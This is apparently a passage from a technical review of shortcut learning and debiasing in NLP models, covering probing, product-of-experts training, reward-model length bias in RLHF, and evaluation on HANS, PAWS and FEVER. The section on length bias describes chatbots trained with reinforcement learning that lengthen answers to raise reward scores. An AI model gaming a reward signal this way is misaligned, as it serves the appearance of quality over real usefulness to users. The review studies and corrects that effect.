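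Robustness also does not require the shortcut to become more extractable. In *Feature-Level Debiased Natural Language Understanding*, Lyu, Li and colleagues (2022) train BERT with an extra loss that pulls each example's representation towards those of examples with the same label but dissimilar shortcut features, and pushes it away from those with a different label but similar shortcut features. On MNLI, compression for overlap fell from 3.3 to 2.8, while accuracy on HANS rose from 61.2% to 68.3% and ordinary accuracy stayed at 84.2%. In the same experiments, product of experts raised compression to 3.7 and HANS accuracy to 67.3%. Confidence regularisation had the highest compression, 4.3, and the smallest gain on HANS. A probe could still detect overlap with 85% accuracy after training with the extra loss, so the loss had weakened the information but not removed it.

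### Extractable information and later classifiers

A successful probe does not prove that the model's classifier uses the information, or even that the representation encodes that exact property. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) notes that a probe for grammatical category may succeed by recognising individual words. A probe for word overlap could similarly rely in part on label information in the representation, since most MNLI pairs with full overlap are entailments. Mendelson and Belinkov checked for this by analysing the examples separately by label, and found the same trends. They did not test whether the classifier uses the information the probe finds.

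Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov (2022), in *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters*, studied gender bias in a model that predicts a person's occupation from a short biography. They measured how strongly the model's accuracy gap between women and men correlates, across occupations, with the share of women in the occupation. When they left RoBERTa unchanged and trained only a linear classifier on gender-balanced data, this correlation was just 0.15. A classifier therefore need not use information that a probe could extract from the same representation.

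A debiased model can also start using gender information again. When Orgad and colleagues fine-tuned all of RoBERTa on balanced data, the correlation was 0.32, compared with 0.76 for ordinary fine-tuning. They then froze everything but the last layer and retrained that layer on the original, unbalanced data, which raised the correlation to 0.70. Across their models, compression for gender predicted this measure better after retraining (R² = 0.30) than before it (0.05), so extractability is a better guide to what a later classifier might learn than to what the present one does.

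Stacey, Minervini and colleagues (2020) ran the closest test for a dataset shortcut in *Avoiding the Hypothesis-Only Bias in Natural Language Inference via Ensemble Adversarial Training*. They trained a recurrent network on SNLI with one or more hypothesis-only classifiers as adversaries, then froze its sentence representations and trained new hypothesis-only classifiers on them. The best new classifier reached 66% accuracy without adversarial training, 62% with one adversary and 53% with 20. Always choosing the most frequent label gives 34%, so a later classifier could still relearn much of the shortcut.

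The result also depends on the type of classifier. After training against ten linear adversaries, a new linear classifier recovered 56%, but a non-linear one recovered 66%. A low score from a linear probe like Mendelson and Belinkov's would therefore not show that a shortcut is gone.

Stacey and colleagues also compared their method, training against 20 adversaries, with the product of experts as Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues had applied it to the same kind of network. On SNLI hard, where the shortcut fails, the product of experts gained 4.2 points and adversarial training gained 1.7, even though adversarial training removed more of the shortcut from the representation. Over 13 test sets, the average gain was 1.2 points for the product of experts and 2.5 for adversarial training, but about four-fifths of the adversarial gain came from two datasets on which ordinary training scored only 38%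 and 30%.

Neither retraining experiment used a model debiased with the product of experts. A direct test would be to freeze such a model's encoder, retrain its classifier on MNLI with the ordinary loss, and measure accuracy on HANS again.

### Acting on the representation

Singh (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Shortcut Reliance in Language Models with Probe-Based Representation Entanglement*, proposes that a shortcut does harm when the model encodes it in the same direction as the task. At every layer, Singh trains one linear probe for the label, with weights w_c, and one for the shortcut, with weights w_s, and computes

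|cos(w_c, w_s)| = |w_c·w_s| / (‖w_c‖·‖w_s‖)

The result is 0 if the two directions are at right angles and 1 if they lie on the same line.

The experiments use Gemma 3 1B and Llama 3.2 1B, two small instruction-tuned models, fine-tuned on data with shortcuts of adjustable strength. Two of the shortcuts are artificial additions to SST-2, a dataset of positive and negative film-review sentences. One puts negative sentences in capitals and positive ones in lower case, and the other gives each label a different speaker prefix. The third shortcut is word overlap in a two-label version of MNLI. With the capitalisation shortcut in 99% of the training examples, Llama's accuracy on normal sentences fell from 93.2% to 49.0% and Gemma's from 91.8% to 60.2%. The cosine in the deeper layers was about 0.26 to 0.34. Probes detected the speaker prefix almost perfectly, but the cosine was lower and Gemma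 still scored 84.2% on sentences without the prefix.

Singh concludes that alignment with the task predicts harm better than extractability does. Comparing the speaker prefix with word overlap weakens this conclusion. In the charts, the cosine ranges from roughly 0.06 to 0.15 for both shortcuts. Yet in Llama, the gap between accuracy with and without the shortcut was 30 points for the prefix and 15 for overlap. In Gemma, the gap was about 15 points for each.

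Singh also adds a penalty that discourages the last layer from aligning the two directions. At 99% shortcut strength, the penalty raised shortcut-free accuracy with the capitals shortcut from 69.6% to 79.6% for Llama and from 61.2% to 71.2% for Gemma. With the overlap shortcut, accuracy rose from 80.2% to 90.2% for Llama and from 81.3% to 91.3% for Gemma. It barely changed with the speaker prefix. All four gains are exactly 10.0 points, which would be a remarkable coincidence in separate training runs, and the comparison uses a single seed. The size of the gains should be replicated before anyone relies on it. Training the probe also requires a named shortcut and examples labelled for it.

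In *Weakly Supervised Shortcut Learning Mitigation Using Sparse Autoencoders*, Ahsan, Tawadros and colleagues (2026) edit a trained model's representations without changing its weights. They use a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a representation as a larger set of units, only a few of which are active at a time, and then reconstructs the original from them. Each unit is meant to represent one recognisable feature. Ahsan and colleagues correlate each unit with the presence of the shortcut in a small annotated dataset, set the 1% with the highest correlations to zero, and pass the reconstruction to the unchanged classifier.

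All their data are images. In the ISIC collection of skin-lesion photographs, coloured bandages appear in half of the benign cases and 0.5% of the malignant ones. With 25 annotated images per group, the accuracy of ResNet50, a standard image network, on the worst-performing group rose from 33.5% to 74.9% on ISIC and from 67.9% to 83.3% on the Waterbirds photographs. The older AlexNet ended lower on both, rising from 38.6% to 52.8% on ISIC and from 20.2% to 41.2% on Waterbirds. When the researchers instead retrained AlexNet's last layer on the annotated images, it reached 58.4% on Waterbirds.

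This is more direct evidence than a probe gives, because changing the units changed the classifier's predictions. But bandages are irrelevant to whether a tumour is benign, as is a lake to a bird's species, so a model loses nothing it needs when these features are removed. By contrast, when Joshi and colleagues erased word overlap from RoBERTa, accuracy fell on the pairs that debiasing is supposed to improve.

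## Length bias in reward models

Chatbot training has a shortcut problem of the same kind. A reward model is a language model fine-tuned to score answers, usually through a linear layer that outputs one number. People compare two answers to the same prompt, and the model learns to give the one they prefer a higher score. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the standard formula for such comparisons, the probability that people prefer answer y_w to answer y_l depends only on the difference between their scores. The loss for prompt x is

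L = −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

where r is the score and σ is the two-label form of the softmax used earlier. Reinforcement learning then trains a chatbot to write answers that get high scores. A penalty keeps it close to its starting point, because the reward model is less reliable on unfamiliar kinds of text.

Length becomes a shortcut because people tend to choose longer answers. In *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025) report that the longer answer was preferred in 58% of the test pairs they took from the AI company Anthropic's preference dataset. This is a weak shortcut for a classifier, but reinforcement learning strengthens any behaviour that raises the score, and a chatbot can easily add words. In *Loose lips sink ships*, Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023) trained a model to summarise texts with and without the penalty. Without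 it, the average summary length rose from 51 to 220, and GPT-4 preferred the shorter summaries by 58% to 42%.

### A second reward model for length

Shen and colleagues apply the product of experts to this problem. Their main reward model has 7 billion parameters and starts from a model fine-tuned to follow instructions. The bias-only model is a version of BLOOMZ with 560 million parameters. They add random noise to its token embeddings, the vectors that represent the input words. The noise obscures what the words mean but doesn't change how many there are, so length should be one of the few cues left.

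The bias-only model also has a higher learning rate, so that it learns simple patterns first. The paper describes this rate as typically three times the main model's, but the reported values, 0.000008 and 0.000005, differ by a factor of only 1.6. The bias-only model does not receive length as a feature, so it is a weak learner and may learn other simple cues too.

Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues gave their bias-only model its own loss. Shen and colleagues instead train both models on the loss of the combined score, so they rely on differences in size, learning rate and noise to ensure that only the small model learns about length. They discard the small model before reinforcement learning and use only the large model's scores.

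### The product for preference pairs

A comparison has two possible outcomes, so the two-label form of the product applies. Let u be the main model's score for the preferred answer minus its score for the other answer, and let b be the same difference for the bias-only model. For preference pairs, the product then becomes a sum of reward differences, and the loss is

L = −log σ(u + b)

The size of its slope with respect to u, σ(−u − b), is the strength of the training signal.

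Suppose the main model scores two answers equally, so u = 0, and the bias-only model scores the longer one higher by 1.5. The signal would be 0.50 without the bias-only model, whichever answer people preferred. Adding the bias-only model lowers the signal to 0.18 if people preferred the longer answer and raises it to 0.82 if they preferred the shorter one.

These signals balance if people prefer the longer answer in 82% of such pairs. If they prefer it in only 58%, the signals average 0.24 in favour of the shorter answer, and the main model over-corrects. As with classifiers, the result depends on how well the bias-only model is calibrated.

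The formula printed in *Loose lips sink ships* instead takes logarithms of the raw scores, which is impossible for negative scores, and some of the paper's average scores are negative. It then applies a softmax, which would keep the combined scores between 0 and 1, so the loss could not fall below 0.31. The intended formula is probably the sum of differences.

### Shorter answers of similar or better quality

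Shen and colleagues used Anthropic's "helpful and harmless" comparisons and rm-static, a dataset derived from them. They trained three chatbots of about 7 billion parameters with an ordinary reward model and with the debiased one. The table gives the average answer length, probably in characters, since the paper limits answers to 512 tokens.

| Chatbot and test prompts | Before reinforcement learning | Ordinary reward model | Product |
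|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ, helpful and harmless | 502 | 513 | 507 |
| LLaMA, helpful and harmless | 468 | 503 | 485 |
| Alpaca, helpful and harmless | 513 | 689 | 586 |
| BLOOMZ, rm-static | 494 | 517 | 501 |
| LLaMA, rm-static | 473 | 513 | 489 |
| Alpaca, rm-static | 532 | 721 | 617 |

The product of experts removes between 51% and 70% of the length that reinforcement learning adds. Quality does not seem to suffer. With ties counted as half a win, human judges preferred the debiased Alpaca chatbot to the ordinary one in 57.5% of comparisons, GPT-4 in 59.6% and the automatic evaluator AlpacaFarm in 61.4%. The human evaluation used a limited number of samples, and the paper gives no margins of error.

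The debiased chatbot beat the model from before reinforcement learning by a smaller margin, winning 54.2% of the human comparisons. Ordinary reinforcement learning may therefore have made Alpaca slightly worse, and the debiased reward model may have mostly prevented that harm.

The paper also reports higher reward scores at shorter lengths, but its figures do not consistently support this. On the helpful and harmless prompts, four of the five reward models used for evaluation score the debiased Alpaca chatbot slightly lower than the ordinary one. On rm-static, three of the five score it slightly higher.

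A control experiment raises a more serious doubt. Shen and colleagues also trained an Alpaca chatbot on the bias-only model's scores alone. Its rm-static answers averaged 713 in length, yet four of the five reward models, including both trained with a product of experts, gave it the highest average score of any chatbot. Either the debiased models still reward length, or the bias-only model had learned something about quality.

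The bias-only model's accuracy suggests that it can learn about quality. In a comparison of BLOOMZ models, the bias-only model chose the preferred answer in 56.4% of pairs at 560 million parameters and 66.7% at 7.1 billion, while the main model scored 57.1% and 67.5%. Always choosing the longer answer would score about 58% on the related data that Zhao and colleagues used, so the larger bias-only model must have learned more than length, though the smaller one may not have.

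The debiased reward models still somewhat favour longer answers. The rank correlation between score and length fell from 0.39 to 0.24 for BLOOMZ, from 0.26 to 0.24 for LLaMA and from 0.18 to 0.14 for Alpaca. Alpaca had the weakest correlation but the largest increase in length, so the correlation on a fixed set of answers poorly predicts how much reinforcement learning will lengthen answers.

### When the longer answer is better

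A longer answer may contain an explanation or evidence that the shorter one lacks, and some users ask for detail, so correcting for length can remove part of what the reward model should learn. On HANS, grammar determines the right answer, but no comparable rule determines how much a longer explanation is worth.

Preference data cannot settle this either. Suppose the main model's score for every long answer rises by c and the bias-only model's score falls by c. The sum u + b stays the same for every pair, and so does the loss. *BA-DPO* (Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi, 2026) proves this for a model in which each annotator has a separate bias. The comparisons can show that one annotator favours length more than another, but not whether all of them overvalue it. The paper concludes that someone has to choose how much of the shared preference to keep.

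The correction for length can depend on the prompt. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) describes a reward model that scores length and quality separately, then adds the length score back with a weight learned from the prompt. In a single training run, GPT-4o preferred the resulting chatbot to an ordinary one in 37% of comparisons and the ordinary one in 28%, and average response length fell from 261 to 228 tokens.

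It also helps to report accuracy separately for pairs in which people chose the longer answer and pairs in which they chose the shorter one. Zhao and colleagues do this for FiMi-RM, a method that trains a small network to predict the reward from length alone, then trains the reward model to be uncorrelated with that prediction. With Qwen2.5-7B, the method lowered accuracy from 80.7% to 73.6% where people preferred the longer answer and raised it from 56.9% to 65.7% where they preferred the shorter one. By the bell-curve calculation used for HANS and PAWS, the two kinds of pair are about 1.04 standard deviations apart both before and after, so the method mainly reduced the bias towards longer answers. With Gemma2-9B, the separation rose from 0.81 to 0.92, which suggests that the model's judgement improved.

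### The product of experts since 2023

*BA-DPO* also uses the sum of reward differences, cites the 2019 debiasing papers and describes its method as the same construction. The method modifies direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a chatbot on the comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO scores an answer by how much more likely it is under the chatbot than under the starting model. In the simplest version of BA-DPO, the bias-only model is a single number θ, which is added to u if only the preferred answer is long, subtracted if only the other answer is long, and dropped after training.

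Unlike the small BLOOMZ model, θ cannot learn anything about meaning. Ferrara and colleagues tested the correction on 10,461 comparisons by 227 annotators, counting an answer as long if it had at least 1.5 times as many words as the other. Ordinary DPO lengthened answers by 96 tokens for a model with 0.5 billion parameters and by 68 for one with 8 billion. The correction roughly halved both increases. For the smaller model, θ settled at about 0.8, which changes the signal from 0.50 to 0.31 or 0.69 when the model rates both answers equally.

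They also checked for over-correction on held-out comparisons. After ordinary DPO, the smaller model predicted the annotators' choices 13 points more accurately when one answer was long than when neither was. The correction reduced this gap to two points or less. A method with a fixed length penalty removed 77% of the added length but reversed the gap to −4 points, which means it had begun to favour short answers. The added length that remains after the *BA-DPO* correction may reflect real quality, or differences too small to meet the 1.5 threshold.

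Product-of-experts debiasing has nevertheless remained uncommon for reward models. Lamparth and colleagues review 30 papers on correcting biases in preference learning and describe only one, *Loose lips sink ships*, as using it.

### Corrections without a bias-only model

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, correct a finished reward model without retraining it. They collect concise and wordy correct answers to the same school mathematics questions, average the reward model's internal representation over each group, and subtract one average from the other. Scaled to length 1, the difference is a direction p that represents wordiness. They then replace every representation h with

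h − (p·h)·p

This method removes just one direction of a representation, whereas whitening rescales all of them. Unlike the weak learner in *Loose lips sink ships*, it requires someone to name the shortcut and supply examples of it.

The correction reduced length bias in an older reward model based on DeBERTa, lowering the rank correlation between its scores and answer length on the RewardBench2 benchmark from 0.61 to 0.07. Several newer reward models, trained on data chosen to avoid favouring long answers, had the opposite bias and sometimes scored a wordy correct answer below a shorter wrong one. Removing the direction reduced this bias too. Average accuracy on RewardBench2 across five reward models fell from 70.1% to 69.3%.

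Fein and colleagues also used the corrected models to choose the best of 64 answers to each prompt. The average strength of the correlation between length and score among answers to the same prompt fell from 0.10 to 0.04. Length-adjusted win rates improved for four of the five reward models.

Their method did better on both measures than *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (2024), which fits a curve of reward against length and subtracts it from the scores. When Lamparth and colleagues tested that calibration, the average correlation between reward and length across all prompts fell from 0.32 to 0.04. But among answers to the same prompt, all four newer reward models then favoured shorter answers, and in three of them this bias was stronger than the original length bias. Removing the overall correlation is the wrong goal because a chatbot only ever chooses among answers to one prompt.

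A third approach, *DynaCF* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026), also uses down-weighting but doesn't need the second model. During training, it changes the answers without changing their meaning and measures how much the reward model's preference shifts. Pairs with large shifts count less in the loss.

Correcting for length can shorten a chatbot's answers but make it worse in other ways. Lamparth and colleagues trained a chatbot with reinforcement learning and subtracted a penalty for each token from its reward. Average length fell from 204 to 170 tokens, but accuracy on TriviaQA's open trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%, while the chatbot's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84. Without the penalty, accuracy and confidence stayed at their original levels. One likely reason is that expressions of doubt add words and reward models tend to score them poorly.

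This resembles what Mikula and colleagues found in question answering, where correcting one shortcut increased reliance on others. The same could have happened unnoticed with the product of experts, because Shen and colleagues did not measure confidence or factual accuracy separately. Their judges preferred the debiased chatbot, which suggests its overall quality held up, but judges can also mistake confidence for correctness.

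## How far the methods raise out-of-distribution accuracy

Most experiments on these methods use BERT-base and the same few tests, so their results fit in one table. Gao and colleagues compiled the accuracies below, given in per cent, for their paper on kernel whitening. They trained the models in the last three rows themselves and copied the other rows from earlier papers.

| Method | Must someone name the shortcut? | MNLI | HANS | FEVER-Symmetric, version 1 | FEVER-Symmetric, version 2 | Origin of figures |
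|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | – | 84.3 | 61.1 | 55.2 | 63.1 | copied |
| Reweighting | yes | 83.5 | 69.2 | 61.7 | 66.5 | copied |
| Product | yes | 84.1 | 66.3 | 62.0 | 65.9 | copied |
| Learned mixin | yes | 84.2 | 64.0 | 60.4 | 64.9 | copied |
| Confidence regularisation | yes | 84.3 | 69.1 | 60.5 | 66.2 | copied |
| Product plus cross-entropy, TinyBERT | no | 83.6 | 67.3 | 57.7 | 61.4 | copied |
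| Product, small-sample weak learner | no | 80.7 | 68.5 | 59.7 | 65.3 | copied |
| Confidence regularisation, small-sample weak learner | no | 84.3 | 67.1 | 59.8 | 66.0 | copied |
| MoCaD (calibrated product) | no for MNLI, yes for FEVER | 82.3 | 70.7 | 65.9 | 69.1 | copied |
| BERT-flow | no | 82.5 | 69.1 | 64.4 | 67.2 | own runs |
| BERT-whitening, 384 features | no | 83.7 | 70.4 | 65.9 | 68.3 | own runs |
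| Kernel whitening, 384 features | no | 83.9 | 70.9 | 66.2 | 70.3 | own runs |

Some of the copied rows mix results from different papers. In the product-of-experts row, the 66.3% on HANS comes from Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues, but the FEVER-Symmetric scores match those reported by Xiong and colleagues. In the learned-mixin row, the HANS score comes from Clark and colleagues, but the FEVER-Symmetric scores match those reported by Utama and colleagues.

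Every method scores between 64% and 71% on HANS, up from about 61% for ordinary BERT-base. That baseline is uncertain, because papers report anything from 52% to 64% for it. Comparisons within one paper are more reliable, since the two models usually share code and training settings. Six papers make this kind of comparison on HANS between the plain product of experts and ordinary training.

| Paper | Ordinary training | Product | Gain |
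|---|---|---|---|
| Clark and colleagues | 62.4 | 67.9 | 5.5 |
| Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues | 61.9 | 66.3 | 4.4 |
| Utama and colleagues | 61.1 | 69.2 | 8.1 |
| Xiong and colleagues | 61.2 | 68.1 | 6.9 |
| Liu and colleagues | 63.8 | 71.0 | 7.2 |
| Sanh and colleagues (TinyBERT) | 62.4 | 68.8 | 6.4 |

All six papers found that the product raises BERT's score on HANS, by 6.4 points on average, although part of the rise comes from answering "entailment" less often. The papers give much less support for a ranking of methods, because scores for the product alone range from 66.3% to 71.0%, almost the whole range of the first table. Liu and colleagues reused the predictions of Clark and colleagues' bias-only model, and their main model still scored three points higher.

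On the first version of FEVER-Symmetric, the product of experts raised accuracy by four to ten points within individual papers. Over-correction cannot produce such a gain, but the product also removes label frequencies from the main model, which may explain part of it. Honda, Oka and colleagues point out in *Not Eliminate but Aggregate* (2024) that FEVER's training data have twice as many supported claims as refuted ones, whereas the symmetric pairs have equal numbers. When they trained BERT to minimise the loss on whichever label it handled worst, without correcting for any shortcut, accuracy rose from 58.5% to 62.1% on the first version and from 65.1% to 67.9% on the second.

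### Variation between training runs

The 100 BERT models that McCoy and colleagues fine-tuned on MNLI show how much HANS scores vary by chance. The models behaved similarly on MNLI, where pairs of them gave the same label to 93.1% of the development examples on average. All 100 were right on 6,526 of the 9,815 examples, and all 100 were wrong on 526.

On HANS, almost all the variation in accuracy was in the non-entailed pairs. Mean accuracy on these pairs was 28% (standard deviation 12 points) under the broadest overlap rule, 5% (2 points) for contiguous sequences and 13% (4 points) for grammatical units. On pairs that swap subject and object, one model scored 0% and another 66%.

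Averaging the six categories gives a mean HANS score of 57%, with a standard deviation of about two to three points. The debiasing papers report similar standard deviations, mostly between one and four points. With five runs per method and a standard deviation of three points, the difference between two methods' averages has a standard error of 1.9 points. A gain of eight points over ordinary training is four times that, but a two-point difference between two debiasing methods could easily be chance. Detecting a true difference of two points with 80% probability would take about 35 runs of each method.

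HANS scores vary more between runs than they would if a model's errors on different pairs were independent. With 30,000 pairs, independent errors would give a standard deviation below 0.3 points. *The Curse of Performance Instability in Analysis Datasets* (2020) attributes most of the instability on tests like HANS to correlation between examples. HANS has 1,000 pairs from each template, so a model that misreads one construction gets hundreds of pairs wrong together. The paper also found that scores fluctuate throughout training, so they depend on the choice of checkpoint as well as the seed.

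The variation may also reflect two distinct kinds of solution. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) cites a finding that, among the same 100 models, those that do relatively well on the broadest rule and those that fail on it lie in separate low-loss regions of weight space. A debiasing method could then raise the average by making runs more likely to end in the better region, without changing what a good run learns. If a paper reports only a mean and a standard deviation, readers cannot tell whether this happened or every run improved.

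### Settings chosen on the test data

Most debiasing methods have a strength parameter, and all need a stopping point. Ordinary validation data are a poor basis for choosing either, because models with almost the same MNLI accuracy can differ by fifty points on part of HANS. Tu and colleagues also found that HANS accuracy keeps rising after MNLI accuracy has levelled off.

Several papers therefore used the challenge set to make these choices. Clark and colleagues chose the weight of the learned mixin's entropy penalty on test data, and Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues tuned their focal loss separately for each target dataset in their transfer experiments. Honda and colleagues say that Utama and colleagues also used challenge sets to tune the annealing of their weak learner. Honda and colleagues also say that the kernel-whitening paper reports its best in-distribution and out-of-distribution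 scores from different epochs. If so, its MNLI and HANS scores may not come from the same model.

*On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* shows that gains in out-of-distribution accuracy can be misleading, using VQA-CP, a visual question-answering dataset whose common answers differ between training and test data. One experiment prevents an ordinary model from giving the answer it rates highest. Accuracy on yes/no questions in the test set rises from 43% to 82%, while overall accuracy on held-out training data falls from 65% to 31%.

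A second experiment pairs each training question with a random image and penalises the model for giving the correct answer a high probability, since the image no longer supports that answer. A penalty weight of 12 gave the best overall test score, 55.4%. A weight of 5 scored 51.2% overall but did better on open questions (46.0% against 44.2%) and on held-out training data (59.3% against 54.2%). Tuning on the test set therefore selected the more over-corrected model.

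Researchers normally measure in-distribution accuracy by retraining the model on a more balanced dataset, but the two settings differed by only two points there, so this check would have hidden most of the difference. The paper recommends holding out 8,000 of VQA-CP's training examples and testing the same trained model on both those examples and the test set.

PAWS is easier to exploit in this way than HANS because most PAWS pairs are not paraphrases, while the two HANS labels are equally common.

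To test how existing methods perform without access to challenge sets, Honda and colleagues reran seven of them with five seeds each and selected epochs using only in-distribution data. Ordinary BERT scored 55.2% on HANS, with a standard deviation of 4.2 points. Confidence regularisation with a weak learner scored 63.7%, and the other six methods scored between 55.8% and 62.0%. On PAWS, none of the seven improved on ordinary BERT's 36.7%.

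Honda and colleagues conclude that the methods help little under these conditions, but in their rerun confidence regularisation beat ordinary BERT by 8.5 points on HANS. The original paper reported a gain of 5.6 points, so tuning on the challenge set cannot explain the rerun's gain. On the two versions of FEVER-Symmetric, the same method gained only 1.2 and 1.4 points. The rerun did not include the product of experts or kernel whitening.

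### Effects on other tests

People usually debias a model to make it handle new data better in general, but a higher HANS score does not guarantee this. Liu and colleagues used product-of-experts to train BERT models on MNLI, correcting a single shortcut in each, and evaluated each model on a range of tests.

Several of these tests target other weaknesses. One contains premise-hypothesis pairs in which typical wording patterns suggest the wrong label. Another contains pairs that a simple classifier based on individual words and word pairs confidently mislabels. A third swaps the premise and hypothesis, which should not change whether they contradict each other. The general score averages results on four datasets that do not target any particular shortcut.

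| Test | Ordinary training | Product, word overlap | Product, hypothesis only | Product, sentence length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HANS | 63.8 | 71.0 | 63.8 | 59.5 |
| SNLI hard | 72.2 | 71.4 | 71.8 | 72.3 |
| Misleading wording patterns | 73.9 | 70.1 | 73.0 | 73.3 |
| Misleading words and word pairs | 65.4 | 64.2 | 68.9 | 66.9 |
| Related and opposite word meanings | 85.6 | 87.8 | 85.0 | 85.5 |
| Swapped sentences | 82.6 | 81.7 | 82.3 | 83.7 |
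| Mismatched length | 82.2 | 81.7 | 81.1 | 82.7 |
| General score | 58.0 | 56.6 | 56.7 | 57.5 |
| MNLI | 83.5 | 82.8 | 83.3 | 80.9 |

Correcting for word overlap raised accuracy on HANS but lowered it on five of the other six targeted tests, whose average fell from 77.0% to 76.2%. The general score also fell. The losses are small: the largest, on misleading wording patterns, was about 14 of roughly 370 pairs. The comparison also has no standard deviations. Still, these results don't suggest that the gain on HANS carries over to other data.

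Debiasing did not always raise accuracy, even on challenge sets for the shortcut it targeted. When Liu and colleagues used a hypothesis-only model, reweighting helped on these sets, but product-of-experts lowered accuracy by 0.4 points on SNLI hard and by 0.9 points on misleading wording patterns. The product-of-experts results contradict their statement that each correction helps on the challenge sets for its own shortcut. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues did find gains on hard subsets using product-of-experts with a hypothesis-only model, so the details of training or of the bias-only model seem to matter.

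### Reliance on a second shortcut

On real datasets, researchers can rarely tell what a debiased model uses in place of the old shortcut, because nobody knows all the shortcuts the data contain. Ravichander, Stacey and Rei (2023), in *When and Why Does Bias Mitigation Work?*, avoided this problem by building six small datasets with two known shortcuts each. The bias-only model covers one, the targeted shortcut, but not the other, the hidden shortcut. The two shortcuts are independent of each other and of the feature that determines the correct label.

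In one dataset, for example, a model must predict whether "What the group hate most is the sickness" entails the same sentence with "illness" in place of "sickness". The answer depends on whether the two words are synonyms or antonyms. For the targeted shortcut, the researchers replaced "hate" with "like" in some entailments and with "love" in some non-entailments. For the hidden shortcut, they added an opening phrase to each sentence, using the same phrase for both sentences in entailments and different phrases in non-entailments. Three of the other datasets use sequences of ten numbers, to rule out effects of what BERT has already learned about language.

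They measured reliance on a shortcut as the share of predictions that match the label the shortcut suggests. A model that ignores the shortcut would score about 50%. The table also gives accuracy on test examples without either shortcut, where guessing scores about 50%. Each figure is the average of five BERT runs.

| Task | Targeted shortcut, ordinary | Targeted shortcut, product | Hidden shortcut, ordinary | Hidden shortcut, product | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, product |
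|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which first number is greater | 98.6 | 50.2 | 53.4 | 60.3 | 94.5 | 94.0 |
| Which sum is greater | 97.8 | 49.9 | 60.6 | 62.7 | 83.0 | 80.8 |
| Is a sum divisible by 7, 11 or 13 | 97.9 | 50.2 | 68.7 | 99.2 | 49.9 | 50.0 |
| Synonyms and antonyms | 90.2 | 49.5 | 75.0 | 100.0 | 67.6 | 70.1 |
| "And" and "or" | 84.7 | 49.5 | 63.7 | 74.6 | 100.0 | 93.8 |
| What a pronoun refers to | 92.4 | 47.7 | 72.7 | 100.0 | 50.2 | 50.6 |

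In every dataset, product of experts removed reliance on the targeted shortcut but increased reliance on the hidden one. On divisibility and pronouns, the two tasks that BERT could not learn at all, the debiased model followed the hidden shortcut almost completely. A challenge set for the targeted shortcut alone would have shown a clear success on both tasks. Reweighting gave similar results.

Confidence regularisation lowered reliance on the hidden shortcut on three of the six tasks, for example from 72.7% to 65.2% on pronouns. This contradicts Ravichander and colleagues' claim that debiasing consistently increases that reliance. However, the method also left more of the targeted shortcut in place on pronouns, at 68.3%.

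They also repeated the experiment without a hidden shortcut. Product-of-experts raised accuracy on the greater-number task from 86.7% to 95.2% but lowered it on sums from 85.3% to 69.8%. Accuracy on the divisibility and pronoun tasks stayed within three points of chance. Debiasing thus helped most on the easiest number task, where BERT could learn the rule but the shortcut reduced its accuracy.

The setting is more extreme than MNLI because, in the main experiments, the targeted shortcut seems to match the label whenever it is present. Product-of-experts training therefore gives the model almost no signal on those examples, which effectively shrinks datasets that were already small. The pronoun task had only 2,080 training pairs and might be learnable with more data or a stronger model. However, the researchers repeated the three language tasks with DeBERTa-large, a newer and larger model,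 and found largely similar behaviour.

### Combining experts instead of removing shortcuts

A shortcut that fails on HANS can still be useful elsewhere. In a new dataset its link to the label may grow weaker, reverse or stay the same, and the people who train the model do not know which. Honda and colleagues therefore do not try to remove shortcuts during training. They replace BERT's final classifier with several classifiers, called experts, and a router that assigns each expert a weight for each input. If expert j gives label y the probability e_j(y) and the router gives that expert the weight π_j, the prediction is

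p(y) = π_1·e_1(y) + … + π_J·e_J(y)

This is a mixture, unlike the product of experts. A penalty during training pushes the router to send different inputs to different experts, in the hope that the experts will come to rely on different features. For ordinary data, the model uses the router's weights. For data that may have shifted, Honda and colleagues try two replacements. One averages all the experts equally. The other takes the lowest probability that any expert gives each label, then picks the label for which this lowest probability is highest:

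prediction = the label y with the largest min_j e_j(y)

This second rule minimises the expected error under the worst router weights. Suppose one expert relies on word overlap and assigns probabilities of 0.90 to entailment, 0.08 to neutral and 0.02 to contradiction, while another assigns 0.05, 0.60 and 0.35. Averaging the two equally still makes entailment the most likely label, at 0.475. The worst-case rule instead compares the lowest probability each label receives, which is 0.05 for entailment, 0.08 for neutral and 0.02 for contradiction, and chooses neutral because its lowest probability is the highest of the three.

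With only two labels, as on Quora Question Pairs, the rule always follows the most confident expert, because the lowest probability any expert gives one label is 1 minus the highest probability any expert gives the other. The rule is therefore less cautious than it sounds if the most confident expert uses the shortcut.

| Prediction rule | MNLI | HANS | Quora | PAWS | FEVER | FEVER-Symmetric, version 1 |
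|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BERT | 84.4 ± 0.2 | 55.2 ± 4.2 | 91.5 ± 0.1 | 36.7 ± 3.1 | 86.7 ± 0.2 | 58.5 ± 1.4 |
| Mixture, router's weights | 84.4 ± 0.1 | 59.4 ± 5.5 | 91.4 ± 0.1 | 34.9 ± 1.6 | 87.0 ± 0.5 | 58.9 ± 1.2 |
| Mixture, equal weights | 83.0 ± 1.0 | 63.6 ± 5.7 | 89.1 ± 2.4 | 47.0 ± 8.6 | 87.6 ± 1.2 | 62.2 ± 0.7 |
| Mixture, worst-case rule | 81.0 ± 3.1 | 67.2 ± 4.6 | 83.8 ± 7.3 | 55.7 ± 8.5 | 85.3 ± 6.8 | 61.8 ± 1.2 |

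The worst-case rule gains 12 points on HANS over ordinary BERT, with all settings chosen on in-distribution data. Its absolute score is still within the range of the older methods and varies more between runs. Its PAWS score is still below the 69% that a model gets by labeling every pair "not a paraphrase", so over-correction could explain the gain on PAWS. Training without the router penalty reduced the HANS score from 67.2% to 60.7%, which suggests that sending inputs to different experts helps.

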